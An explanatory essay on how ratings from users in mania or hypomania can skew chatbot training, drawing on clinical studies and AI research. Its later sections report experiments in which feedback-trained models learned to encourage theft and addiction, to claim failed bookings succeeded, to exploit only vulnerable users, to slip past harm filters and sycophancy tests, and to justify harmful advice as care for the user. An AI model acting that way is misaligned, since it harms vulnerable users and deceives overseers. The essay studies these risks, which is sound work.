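*Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) summarises the damage that mania can do. Some people overspend on a few pairs of shoes, while others buy houses and risk bankruptcy. Flirting can lead to infidelity, unwanted pregnancy and the end of a relationship. Divorce and loneliness are more common among people with bipolar disorder.

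People with the disorder also die younger. Kleijburg and colleagues' model of its costs roughly doubles the ordinary death rate to account for physical illness and lifestyle, and multiplies the suicide rate by nearly ten. It applies the extra suicide risk only during depression, because suicide is less common in mania or stable mood. Luksaite and colleagues, however, link mania itself to more suicides. Both could be right if depression follows mania. The clinicians who advised Kleijburg and colleagues said they often saw this, although the researchers found little evidence on how often it happens. Some of the harm from mania may therefore come after the good feeling has ended.

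*Bipolar disorder (update)* estimates that treating a manic episode costs £15,947 in 2014 prices, compared with £1,936 for a bipolar depressive episode. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that 77% of people with mania spend eight weeks in hospital, whereas under 8% of those with depression are admitted. The figures are a crude guide to how people fare, but they do show that people are more likely to be hospitalised during mania, even though it is more likely to feel good.

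Manic and hypomanic episodes can last long enough to mislead a company that checks its ratings against later behaviour. In a study that Kleijburg and colleagues use, a quarter of patients were still manic after 15 weeks, and a quarter of those with hypomania still had it after six. Meta's researchers checked in the second week of use whether people who gave hearts had stayed, and an episode could easily last longer than that.

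### How a good mood can feed itself

Most good moods fade, but in mania or hypomania the mood can keep rising. Luksaite and colleagues review several explanations psychologists have proposed for this. None of the models they describe deals with chatbots, so what follows about an assistant's praise is inference. A later section describes actual cases.

According to June Gruber's positive emotion persistence model (2011), people with bipolar disorder have stronger positive emotions that last longer and appear in more situations, including ones where they don't fit. Praise might prolong these emotions, but they can start without it. A user who is delighted by almost everything might therefore rate even a dull answer highly.

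Other researchers put more weight on goals. Robin Nusslock and colleagues suggest that people with bipolar disorder are unusually sensitive to rewards, so the prospect of success makes them pursue it with more activity and less sleep. Sheri Johnson and colleagues found that manic symptoms tended to increase after people reached a goal. If an assistant calls a user's theory brilliant, the user may feel that he has reached his goal even though the theory is untested.

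Kirkland and colleagues cite research that comes close to testing this step, in which people at risk of hypomania felt more positive than others after being falsely told they had succeeded. That shows a stronger emotional response to undeserved praise, but not that the praise led to an episode. Disagreement may also be risky, since Luksaite and colleagues write that the extra activity in Nusslock's model can appear particularly when something blocks a person's progress. If the assistant flatly disagreed, the man might work on his theory with more determination.

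The integrative cognitive model, developed by Warren Mansell and colleagues, concerns how people interpret their own state. It describes a loop:

1. A person notices a change, such as more energy or a better mood.
2. They give it an extreme meaning, for example "I can achieve anything".
3. They act on that belief, perhaps by working without a break or seeking out company.
4. The activity lifts their mood further, which makes the belief more convincing.

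Mansell and colleagues call the actions in the third step ascent behaviours. People can also interpret a change in mood as a threat ("I will fail and make a fool of myself") and withdraw to calm themselves down. An assistant that praises the person could contribute to this loop at the second step, by agreeing with the extreme interpretation. A long, exciting conversation in the middle of the night could also be an ascent behaviour, whatever the assistant said, because it keeps the person stimulated and awake.

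Dominic Lam and colleagues also describe a loop between rising mood and striving for goals, driven by beliefs such as "If I try hard, I should be able to excel at anything". But their model adds the belief that one doesn't need other people's approval. Someone who really held that belief might shrug off an assistant's compliments.

Patients' accounts suggest that praise does matter to many of them. In one interview study in Luksaite and colleagues' review, a woman said she found negative feedback easy to ignore when her mood was high. Patients in other studies said they noticed positive feedback more. In a study of 219 patients, praise from others was one of the advantages people saw in their creative periods. These are memories of past episodes, and few of the patients can have been using an AI assistant at the time. Still, these accounts suggest that an elated user would take in an assistant's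 compliments more readily than its doubts.

Dwelling on success may have a similar effect to hearing praise. *Psychometric properties and utility of the Responses to Positive Affect questionnaire* (Kraiss, ten Klooster and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that link manic symptoms to self-focused positive rumination, which means thinking repeatedly about one's own good qualities and goals. An assistant that kept bringing up the man's talent would help him do this.

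That doesn't mean the assistant should try to bring him down. In a study of people in remission, those who habitually suppressed their good feelings had more depressive and manic symptoms over the next six months. But the suppression may not have caused the symptoms. Dunn suggests that people who have been through the consequences of mania may learn to fear good moods. If so, people prone to relapse might suppress good feelings because they have relapsed before.

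None of these models covers the whole experience. Luksaite and colleagues point out that Gruber's model doesn't specify what people believe about their highs, and that the goal-based models leave out plain enjoyment.

### How people judge their highs

Luksaite and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, covering 610 people with bipolar disorder, to find out what they valued about mania and hypomania. People described intense pleasure, energy, confidence, easier relationships, greater ability and more creativity. Some said that colours, sounds or tastes became more vivid. Richardson, one of the reviewers, had earlier written that mania feels like "you will win the lottery, you know the cure for cancer".

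The review can't show how common these views are, because it left out people who saw nothing positive in their highs. A survey by Folstad and Mansell, one of the 13 studies, gives a better idea. Of 103 people who said they had bipolar disorder, 75 (73%) said they would remove it permanently if they could. But they were deciding about the whole disorder, so someone who loved being manic might still give it up to be free of depression. Others might hate mania but keep the disorder because it had become part of who they were.

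People may answer quite differently when asked about mania alone. Richardson describes a group of ten patients learning to prevent relapses. Only one wanted to stop having mania. This was one group in one clinic, but it shows why clinicians can't assume that patients want help with a high.

Some people with bipolar disorder distinguish being high from being happy. Russell and Moss interviewed four people with the diagnosis, who enjoyed the excitement of a high but also described chaos and damaged relationships. They associated happiness with peace, self-acceptance and connection to other people. Four interviews can't establish what most patients think, but they show that a person can enjoy a state and, on reflection, want something else from life.

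### Insight during an episode

People in an episode may also be unable to see that they are ill. Psychiatrists call awareness of one's illness and need for treatment "insight", and several studies have found that people have less of it during mania than during depression or remission. It tends to return as the manic symptoms fade.

Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, studied 52 people in a Taiwanese hospital. Clinicians rated the severity of each patient's mania and, separately, how well the patient understood it. The correlation between severe mania and poor insight was .81, which is high.

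Part of this correlation comes from the way the insight scale works. Fourteen of its 17 items cover awareness of individual symptoms. Patients score 0 for a symptom they don't have, and from 1 (fully aware) to 5 (unaware) for one they do. Recovered patients therefore get low scores, which count as good insight, because they have few symptoms left.

The other three items avoid this problem. They cover whether patients know that they have the disorder, think medication works and recognise the social consequences. Poor scores on these items correlated with the severity of mania (.37), after adjustment for two tests of mental ability. This figure may be slightly too high, because the mania scale also includes a rating of insight. But elevated mood on its own had a similar correlation (.35), so overlap between the scales can't fully explain the link.

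The patients had spent an average of three weeks in hospital, and most no longer had severe symptoms. Chang and Huang's results are therefore weak evidence about someone at the height of an episode, whose insight may be worse.

People who describe mania fondly don't always lack insight into their illness. Luksaite and colleagues cite patients who valued heightened perceptions that they recognised as psychotic, and warn that clinicians can put people off treatment by dismissing what they like about their highs. A user who knows he is ill can still enjoy the feeling and click thumbs-up for a reply that encourages it.

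*Bipolar disorder (update)* mentions advance statements, in which people set out how they would like to be treated if an episode limits their ability to decide. Their judgement while well can then guide how others respond to what they want while ill. A company that trains on clicks has no such record, and gives a click made during an episode the same weight as one made a month before it.

### Do people in mania overstate how well they are?

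If elation inflates people's answers, people in mania should report a better quality of life than people in a stable mood. *Quality of life in bipolar disorder* (Michalak, Yatham and Lam, 2005) reviewed 28 studies, three of which are especially relevant.

Two studies found that people in mania rated their quality of life higher than people in depression did. Russo and colleagues (1997) compared 103 manic inpatients with 138 depressed ones, while Ritsner and colleagues (2002) had only 17 patients, nine of them manic. The difference doesn't establish that the manic patients were overstating their quality of life, because depressed people may see their lives as worse than they are, or mania may be more pleasant than depression.

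Vojta and colleagues (2001) made the most important comparison, between people with mania or hypomania and people in stable mood. They expected manic patients to report a worse quality of life because depressive symptoms so often accompany mania. The 16 people with mania or hypomania scored lower than the 30 in stable mood on the mental-health part of a short questionnaire, the SF-12, and people with depression or a mixed episode scored lower still. A single rating of overall health showed the same pattern, but the difference between mania and stable mood on that measure could have been due to chance.

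On this evidence, people in mania don't on average report doing better than people who are well, which counts against any simple claim that mania inflates self-reports. But the SF-12 includes questions about whether people have felt calm and whether emotional problems have kept them from getting things done, so an agitated person could score badly while feeling thrilled. The average across 16 people also combines those who were euphoric with those who were irritable or miserable. The euphoric people are presumably more likely to send hearts, and Vojta and colleagues don't report their answers separately.

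Missing answers are another problem. Manic patients were less likely to respond in Russo and colleagues' study, and in a later trial by Revicki and colleagues (2003), only 43% of 120 people hospitalized with acute mania completed the quality-of-life questionnaire. Those who answered may have been calmer than the rest. Feedback buttons have the same problem because companies learn only about the users who click.

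Outside evidence would help to show whether self-ratings are accurate. MacQueen and colleagues found that among people in stable mood, self-ratings agreed well with clinicians' ratings of their functioning. Atkinson and colleagues, however, found that patients with schizophrenia rated their quality of life higher than patients with bipolar disorder or depression did, although it was worse by objective measures. Self-ratings can therefore be good evidence for some groups but misleading in comparisons between others. A better test would be to question the same people during mania and after recovery, and check both sets of answers against their work, health and relationships. Michalak and colleagues list studies that follow people over time and more studies of people in mania among the field's main needs.

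### What is a day of mania worth?

To compare treatments, health economists have assigned mania a numerical value. They often use the standard gamble, in which a person imagines living in a state of health, such as depression, and considers a treatment that gives perfect health with probability p and otherwise causes immediate death. The researcher varies p until the person has no preference between the treatment and staying in that state. That p becomes the state's value, on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death.

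Chatterton, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cost–utility analysis of adjunctive psychosocial therapies in bipolar disorder*, found only one study that had used this method to value all three main states of the disorder. That study, by Revicki and colleagues, reported values of 0.80 for stable mood, 0.54 for mania and 0.29 for depression. A value of 0.54 means that, to escape mania, people would on average accept a treatment with a 46% chance of killing them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mania is a happy state.

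These answers came from 96 people with bipolar I disorder, some in hospital and some not, according to Kleijburg and colleagues. NICE's *Health economics*, an appendix from the body that advises England's health service on treatments, reports that its own value for mania came from American outpatients with bipolar disorder who judged written descriptions. NICE doesn't name the study there, but it is probably the same one. If so, the 0.54 reflects how people who knew the disorder judged mania when they read about it, and most of them were probably not manic at the time. A heart sent at four in the morning comes from someone who is manic, and their judgement may be very different.

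The states rank in a different order under the disability weights from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much health people lose to different illnesses. The project gives each condition a weight from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). The table reverses these weights so that higher numbers are better in both columns.

| State | Revicki and colleagues | Global Burden of Disease, converted |
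|---|---|---|
| Stable mood | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Mania | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Depression | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Mania comes out worse than depression here, but the difference is uncertain. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, and the depression weight is for moderate depression in general because the project had none specific to bipolar disorder. In both columns, mania is far worse than stable mood, which is the comparison that matters when judging whether elation is a sign of health.

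The value for hypomania is less certain. Kleijburg and colleagues found no measured value for people with bipolar II disorder, so they gave hypomania the same 0.80 as stable mood, reasoning that hypomania doesn't severely impair functioning. This is an assumption, but other evidence suggests that mild highs can coincide with a good life.

### Mild highs

Researchers sometimes divide hypomania into a "bright side" of energy, elation and confidence and a "dark side" of irritability, risk-taking and poor concentration. Eisenhut and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,475 Swiss pupils aged 11 to 16. The quarter who scored highest on the bright side reported a better quality of life than pupils who scored high on the dark side or on neither. Pupils with higher bright-side scores tended to have better relationships with parents and friends, a better time at school and less insomnia. Those with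 higher dark-side scores tended to have lower self-esteem, worse moods and more insomnia.

An earlier study of 862 young adults had similar findings. Those who scored high on the bright side were less stressed, more physically active and more confident in their abilities.

Most of these pupils were presumably just lively teenagers. Eisenhut and colleagues didn't diagnose anyone, and they set the threshold at the top quarter, so many pupils were bound to count as "hypomanic". The pupils also reported both measures themselves on the same day, so a good mood alone could produce part of the link. Still, the simplest reading is that a cheerful, energetic person is usually fine.

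Longer-term evidence is also fairly reassuring for most people. The Hypomanic Personality Scale, which Kirkland and colleagues used to measure risk, includes statements such as "I often feel excited and happy for no apparent reason". In a 13-year follow-up study, 25% of people above the scale's high-risk threshold went on to have manic episodes, compared with 10% of the others. That difference is substantial, but three-quarters of the high-risk group had no manic episode. An assistant that treated every exuberant user as a patient would usually be wrong and would insult people.

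### What clinicians ask

To tell a good week from an episode, clinicians ask about more than pleasure. Chang and Huang measured mania with the Young Mania Rating Scale, on which a clinician rates eleven things:

- elevated mood
- activity and energy
- sexual interest
- sleep
- irritability
- the speed and amount of speech
- how well the person's thoughts hang together
- the content of their plans and ideas
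- disruptive or aggressive behaviour
- appearance
- insight

The total score ranges from 0 to 60. Chang and Huang count 6 or below as stable mood, 7 to 20 as a milder manic state, and anything above 20 as acute mania. Elevated mood contributes at most 4 points. Irritability and grandiose or delusional ideas can add up to 8 points each, so a furious patient who feels no happiness can score higher than one who is only euphoric.

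A satisfaction question measures something close to the first item and none of the other ten. It also scores that item in reverse, so more elation looks better.

The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale is quicker. Its five questions cover happiness, self-confidence, sleep, talking and activity over the past week. Kraiss and colleagues note that a total of six or more suggests meaningful manic symptoms. Unlike ratings of an assistant's replies, the answers compare the past week with what is usual for the person. The happiness score runs from 0 for feeling no happier than usual to 4 for feeling happier than usual all week, so a naturally cheerful person who feels the same as always scores 0.

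The Altman scale can also give misleading results. Someone who has just fallen in love or won a promotion could truthfully answer that they have often felt happier, more confident and more active than usual, scoring two points for each answer and six in total. The scale also relies on self-report, which is a problem because the condition can weaken self-awareness. But a person may be able to report sleeping three hours a night even when he can't see it as a symptom, so questions about sleep and activity depend less on his insight than a question about how well he is doing.

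### When regulators measure liking

Drug regulators treat one kind of satisfaction score as a possible warning. When a new medicine acts on the brain, the US Food and Drug Administration may ask for a study of whether people are likely to abuse it. Volunteers who have used drugs recreationally take the medicine, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on separate occasions, without knowing which is which. After each dose, they repeatedly rate how much they like the drug at that moment, usually on a scale from 0 (strong disliking) to 100 (strong liking), with 50 as neutral. Researchers compare the peak scores, and regulators treat much higher "drug liking" for the medicine than for the placebo as a sign of abuse potential.

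A heart on a chatbot's reply also measures how much someone likes something at that moment, but developers who train on it treat a high score as a reason to produce more of the same. The comparison has limits. The volunteers who rate drugs are experienced users, chosen because they can recognise a rewarding effect, and most people who enjoy a chatbot's reply come to no harm. Regulators also approve some drugs that score high on liking, such as opioid painkillers, but restrict how doctors prescribe them. To show that these painkillers work, manufacturers have to run separate trials that measure pain.

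## How a few elated users can shift what an assistant learns

Few users are manic at any one time, so on most subjects other users' ratings outnumber theirs. But elated users may supply most of the ratings on subjects that they raise far more often than other people do. Because a reward model predicts how people will rate a particular reply to a particular message, their approval would then largely decide how the assistant handles those subjects.

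### Four gaps between a rating and wellbeing

A thumbs-up is good evidence that a reply did someone good only if all of these are true:

1. People who rate replies are similar to people who don't.
2. The click means that the person was pleased with the reply.
3. Feeling pleased is a sign that the person is doing well.
4. Nothing that happens after the click would change the verdict.

Few users rate an assistant's replies. Elated users tend to be more active and talkative, so they may well send and rate more messages than others. Flattery can also change which users stay to give ratings. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggest in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that some people may use a flattering chatbot more because it validates them. Others may dislike the flattery and leave, and the company then never gets their negative ratings.

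Users can also react for reasons other than pleasure at a good answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a logged conversation in which a user responded positively after getting the model to break its safety rules. Engagement is even harder to interpret. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), chatbots answered people's goodbyes with emotionally manipulative farewells, which raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger each drove some of this increase. People who found a farewell needy or controlling often wrote back briefly to object, and a company that counts messages would record their objections as engagement.

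Even sincere delight can mislead, because elation may be a symptom of illness. Asking a random sample of users to explain their ratings wouldn't solve this, since the man with the physics theory would truthfully say he was delighted.

He also rates the reply before he sees its consequences. If he gives it a thumbs-up at four in the morning and resigns on Monday, the rating stays in the training data unchanged. The reply may also have lifted his mood and so raised his rating of the next one.

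### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and only the 0.07% is based on any data. OpenAI has estimated that about this share of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A later section examines that estimate.

1. Suppose that 0.07% of users are in an elevated state. They send ten times as many messages as other people and rate replies three times as often, so each of them supplies 30 times as many ratings. Together they supply about 2.1% of all ratings.
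2. Half of their ratings concern grandiose plans, compared with one in 1,000 of other people's. They therefore supply about 91% of the ratings on such plans.
3. They approve of an elating reply 90% of the time and a sober one 30% of the time. Other people approve of the elating reply 40% of the time and the sober one 60%.

On grandiose plans, the elating reply then has an approval rate of about 0.86, against 0.33 for the sober one. If the company pooled all raters regardless of subject, the elating reply would lose, 0.41 to 0.59. Accounting for the subject normally makes a reward model more accurate, but here it means that 2% of the ratings determine the outcome.

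The company might not notice anything wrong. Replies to grandiose plans receive about 1.1% of all ratings, so making those replies elating instead of sober would raise overall approval by about 0.6 percentage points. That would look like a small improvement in a test of a new version.

The example uses guesses for the multipliers for messages and ratings, the shares of ratings that concern grandiose plans, and all four approval rates. The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes and the rest stays the same.

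| Change | Elated users' share of ratings on grandiose plans | Approval of elating reply | Approval of sober reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| They rate no more often than others | 78% | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| They send no more messages than others | 51% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| They neither send more nor rate more often | 26% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Grandiose plans make up 1 in 100 of other people's ratings | 51% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
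| Grandiose plans make up only 1 in 1,000 of elated users' ratings too | 2% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Elated users approve of both replies 90% of the time | 91% | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The elating reply wins whenever elated users supply more than a quarter of the ratings on these plans, so the result doesn't depend much on the 0.07% estimate. If the true share were 30 times smaller and everything else stayed the same, the elating reply would still narrowly win.

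What elated users talk about matters much more. If they discussed grandiose plans no more often than other people, their influence would almost disappear. The result also depends on whether they prefer flattery or like everything. In June Gruber's account of mania, positive emotion spreads to situations where it doesn't fit. This suggests that elated users might approve of the sober reply too, in which case it would narrowly win. But if they favored the elating reply by about two percentage points, that reply would win instead.

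The example also assumes that the reward model can separate grandiose plans from, say, ordinary business ideas. If it separated them only partly, the result would fall between the two extremes. Companies also reward accuracy and safety, and those rewards could outweigh the ratings.

### How training amplifies a preference

A difference in predicted approval affects users only once training acts on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes an assistant more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. They start from an idealised version of the process, in which the policy earns as much reward as it can, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible policy then follows a simple rule:

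new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here, ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is how hard training pushes towards reward (it is not the β in KTO). Suppose the starting model in the worked example writes the elating reply 20% of the time and the sober one 80%. If the reward is the predicted approval rate and β is 5, training multiplies the odds of the elating reply by about 14, and the new model writes it 78% of the time. If the reward were the pooled approval rate instead, the same training would reduce that share to 9%.

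For any behaviour that a reply either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a false belief, Shapira and colleagues show that

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over replies that have it, m₀ is the same average over replies that lack it, and Z is the same average over all replies. Under gentle training, the direction of change depends only on which kind of reply has the higher average reward, but under strong training a few replies with extremely high scores can determine it. The term p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never flatters, so training has little to amplify. Similar results hold if a company leaves the model unchanged and shows users the highest-scoring of several replies, as Chai did.

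Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to people's choices between agreeing and correcting replies. If those choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply is above zero. This average depends on how strong the preferences are as well as how many there are. Suppose people compare one correcting reply with each of ten agreeing ones. For nine of the agreeing replies, 55% of people prefer the agreeing reply, but only 5% prefer the tenth. The log-odds are +0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth, so the average is below zero and the reward favours correction. In the same way, a few very strong preferences for flattery can outweigh many mild ones against it.

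The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

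So the reward favoured the truth on most questions. But these questions had right answers, and the person who asked them didn't rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. If they are right, user feedback is especially prone to this bias, since the man who proposes the physics theory also rates the reply to it.

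They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making sycophancy worse, a penalty subtracted from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the two-reply worked example, a penalty of 0.53 on the elating reply would keep it at 20%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the derivation depends on their knowing which beliefs are false. They can check a quiz answer against a key, but they have no key for a user's plan to leave a job and rewrite physics. The penalty would also leave in place any sycophancy the starting model already had.

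### An experiment with vulnerable simulated users

The worked example leaves open whether a model can learn to flatter only the people who reward flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They used KTO, the method that learns from single likes and dislikes, and repeated it in rounds:

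1. The model talks to simulated users, in 160 conversations per environment.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on these examples, and the updated model starts the next round.

The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 130,000 opening situations for four environments.

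| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful temptation, such as drugs, gambling or overspending | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
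| Political questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first runs, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning the model could win their approval through harmful behaviour. Llama behaved well at first, except in some cases in action advice, but the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

Several of the therapy-talk topics are also common features of mania, including overspending, impulsive decisions and neglected responsibilities. One user is fairly similar to the man with the physics theory. She is a pharmacist who buys lottery tickets, feels certain that a big win is near and is thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever, described the theft as a loan and told her how to avoid detection.

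Williams and colleagues then made most users harder to exploit. In therapy conversations, the model saw a short profile of each user. Gameable users had profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it high ratings when it endorsed their impulses. The other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating nearly everyone else properly. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share of gameable users were even smaller.

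A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually easy clue, so the researchers also tested other clues, making half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users' profiles mentioned red things and other users' profiles mentioned blue ones. The model learned to exploit the gameable users, and did so faster than when their profiles described them as gullible. In another version, all users began the same way and differed only in how they responded. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

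A model could therefore learn to flatter elated users without any concept of mania. Long, excited messages sent in the middle of the night might be a sufficient cue, as long as the people who write them tend to reward flattery.

The researchers' method of selecting examples also helps explain why so few users had such an effect, since choosing the most delighted reactions gives extra weight to people who are easily pleased. When 2% of users are gameable, about three in every 160 conversations involve one. If all three received top ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the ten conversations that counted as thumbs-up. At 0.07%, a gameable user would appear only about once in nine rounds of 160 conversations, but a company with millions of rated conversations would still have plenty of examples.

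### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety training to every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, the added training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction to find harmful replies, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed this even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

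In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline ones that the filter let through. Praise for a physics theory would presumably be harder to filter than advice to steal medicine, since most people who get such praise aren't harmed by it.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran a test for toxic language and two public tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to have written it. The scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but left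 much of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on these tests could have thought the problem was solved.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much either. The researchers took a model from a training run in which 10% of users were gameable and had it write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, although nobody had trained it to write such justifications.

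### How realistic the experiment is

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting users have a good experience after doing something harmful, which can raise their later ratings. The researchers simulated all the users, partly because exposing real people to such models could be unethical. They don't claim that the simulated ratings represent most people's. They argue that a small minority of real users plausibly rate this way, and that this is enough to shift what an assistant learns.

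That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a commercial product. The simulated users' ratings were the only reward in these runs, while companies combine user ratings with other signals. None of the scenarios specifically involves elevated mood. Most of the gameable users wanted permission for something they already suspected was wrong, whereas the man with the physics theory has no such doubts.

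Some evidence from real people supports this. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who judge their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were outsiders, and the model had no information about them. A model rated by the person it is talking to also has information about that person from the conversation.

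### Tests on other models

The harmful behaviour also emerged when Williams and colleagues trained three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The closest independent follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), adapted three of the four environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in this study were gameable, so it didn't retest the 2% result.

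Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to the same message, here five, and reinforces those that score better than the others. The model can learn only from replies it already tends to write. By contrast, in Williams and colleagues' method, one unusual reply among 160 conversations could become a training example. If safety training has made harmful replies very rare, GRPO may never have one to reinforce.

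Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more strongly each model encouraged harm, or agreed with the user's politics, when the user was gameable. This difference tended to shrink with model size in therapy talk (rank correlation −.84) but grow with size in action advice (.81) and political questions (.72).

To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the action-advice environment step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the tendency for larger models to do worse. Larger models came close to being safer, as they were in therapy talk, only after the researchers also stated outright that the users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but also to be better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. An elated user of a general-purpose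 assistant conveys a lot through tone and probably gives no explicit warning, so action advice resembles that situation more closely than therapy talk does.

The models' early behaviour poorly predicted how they would turn out. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model initially treated gameable users the same as others, but the 4-billion-parameter one ended up exploiting gameable users more than much smaller models did. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers examined were also poor predictors. A sycophancy test predicted the results well for action advice but not for therapy talk.

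In therapy talk and action advice, the simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that asked them questions. But when Meta trained its chatbot on real users' heart reactions, the chatbot asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Simulated users may therefore rate careful assistants more highly than real users do.

The 2026 follow-up used only models released in 2024 or earlier. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the far larger models that companies now sell.

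### When a reply changes the mood that rates the next one

The calculations so far treat a user's mood as fixed, but a reply can change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. In its model, the user has a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how the user rates an action, and the action can change the state.

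In the worked example, a calm user approves of sober replies 60% of the time and elating ones 40%, while an elated user approves of elating replies 90% of the time. Suppose one elating reply is enough to make a calm user elated for the rest of the conversation. If the assistant replies only once, a sober reply is more likely to be approved. Over two replies, however, elating replies get 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 expected approvals, compared with 1.2 for sober ones. Over ten, they get 8.5, compared with 6. A single reply is unlikely to have so much effect, but even if it took ten to change the user's mood, elating replies would get more expected approvals in any conversation of 17 replies or longer.

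Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for users with two possible states. A system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about a permanent change in the user if the average reward after the change is high enough compared with the best the system can get without it. This applies to harmful changes and to welcome ones, such as when a tutor gets a bored pupil interested in algebra and so changes how the pupil rates the next lesson.

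With mood, the loop would run as follows:

1. An elating reply lifts the user's mood.
2. In the better mood, the user rates the next reply more generously, and may come to prefer elating replies.
3. Training on those ratings makes elating replies more common.

Some evidence supports each step on its own. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced people's ratings of their mood. The mock job interviews described earlier showed that people in a good mood judge others more favourably. The work on preference training supports the last step. None of this evidence shows the whole loop operating in real users.

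The loop might weaken over time. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) explains changes in people's happiness by the gap between the sentiment they expected and the sentiment of what they wrote during the conversation. If surprise matters this much, praise should lose its effect as a user gets used to it. The user's mood could then settle, or it could take stronger praise to keep lifting it. In someone prone to mania, the mood may keep rising for other reasons, such as lost sleep.

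The loop may operate even if a company's system doesn't plan ahead. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for social chat between January 2024 and April 2025. Its reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time and kept the earlier conversation fixed, so training did not reward the model for putting the user in a mood to rate later replies highly. But taking the training prompts from conversations with the latest version increased one measure of engagement by 10.6% compared with using prompts from older versions. If a version elates some users, their elated messages can become training material for the next version.

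Meta also judged each version by users' engagement over a week, so a user who became elated early in the test could count in the new version's favour for the rest of that week. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%.

In the same project, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, active users engaged with the twelfth version 2.9% less. The developers concluded that the model had over-optimised the reward, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. A live test can catch this failure when a high score doesn't produce engagement, but elated users would probably provide both the high score and the engagement.

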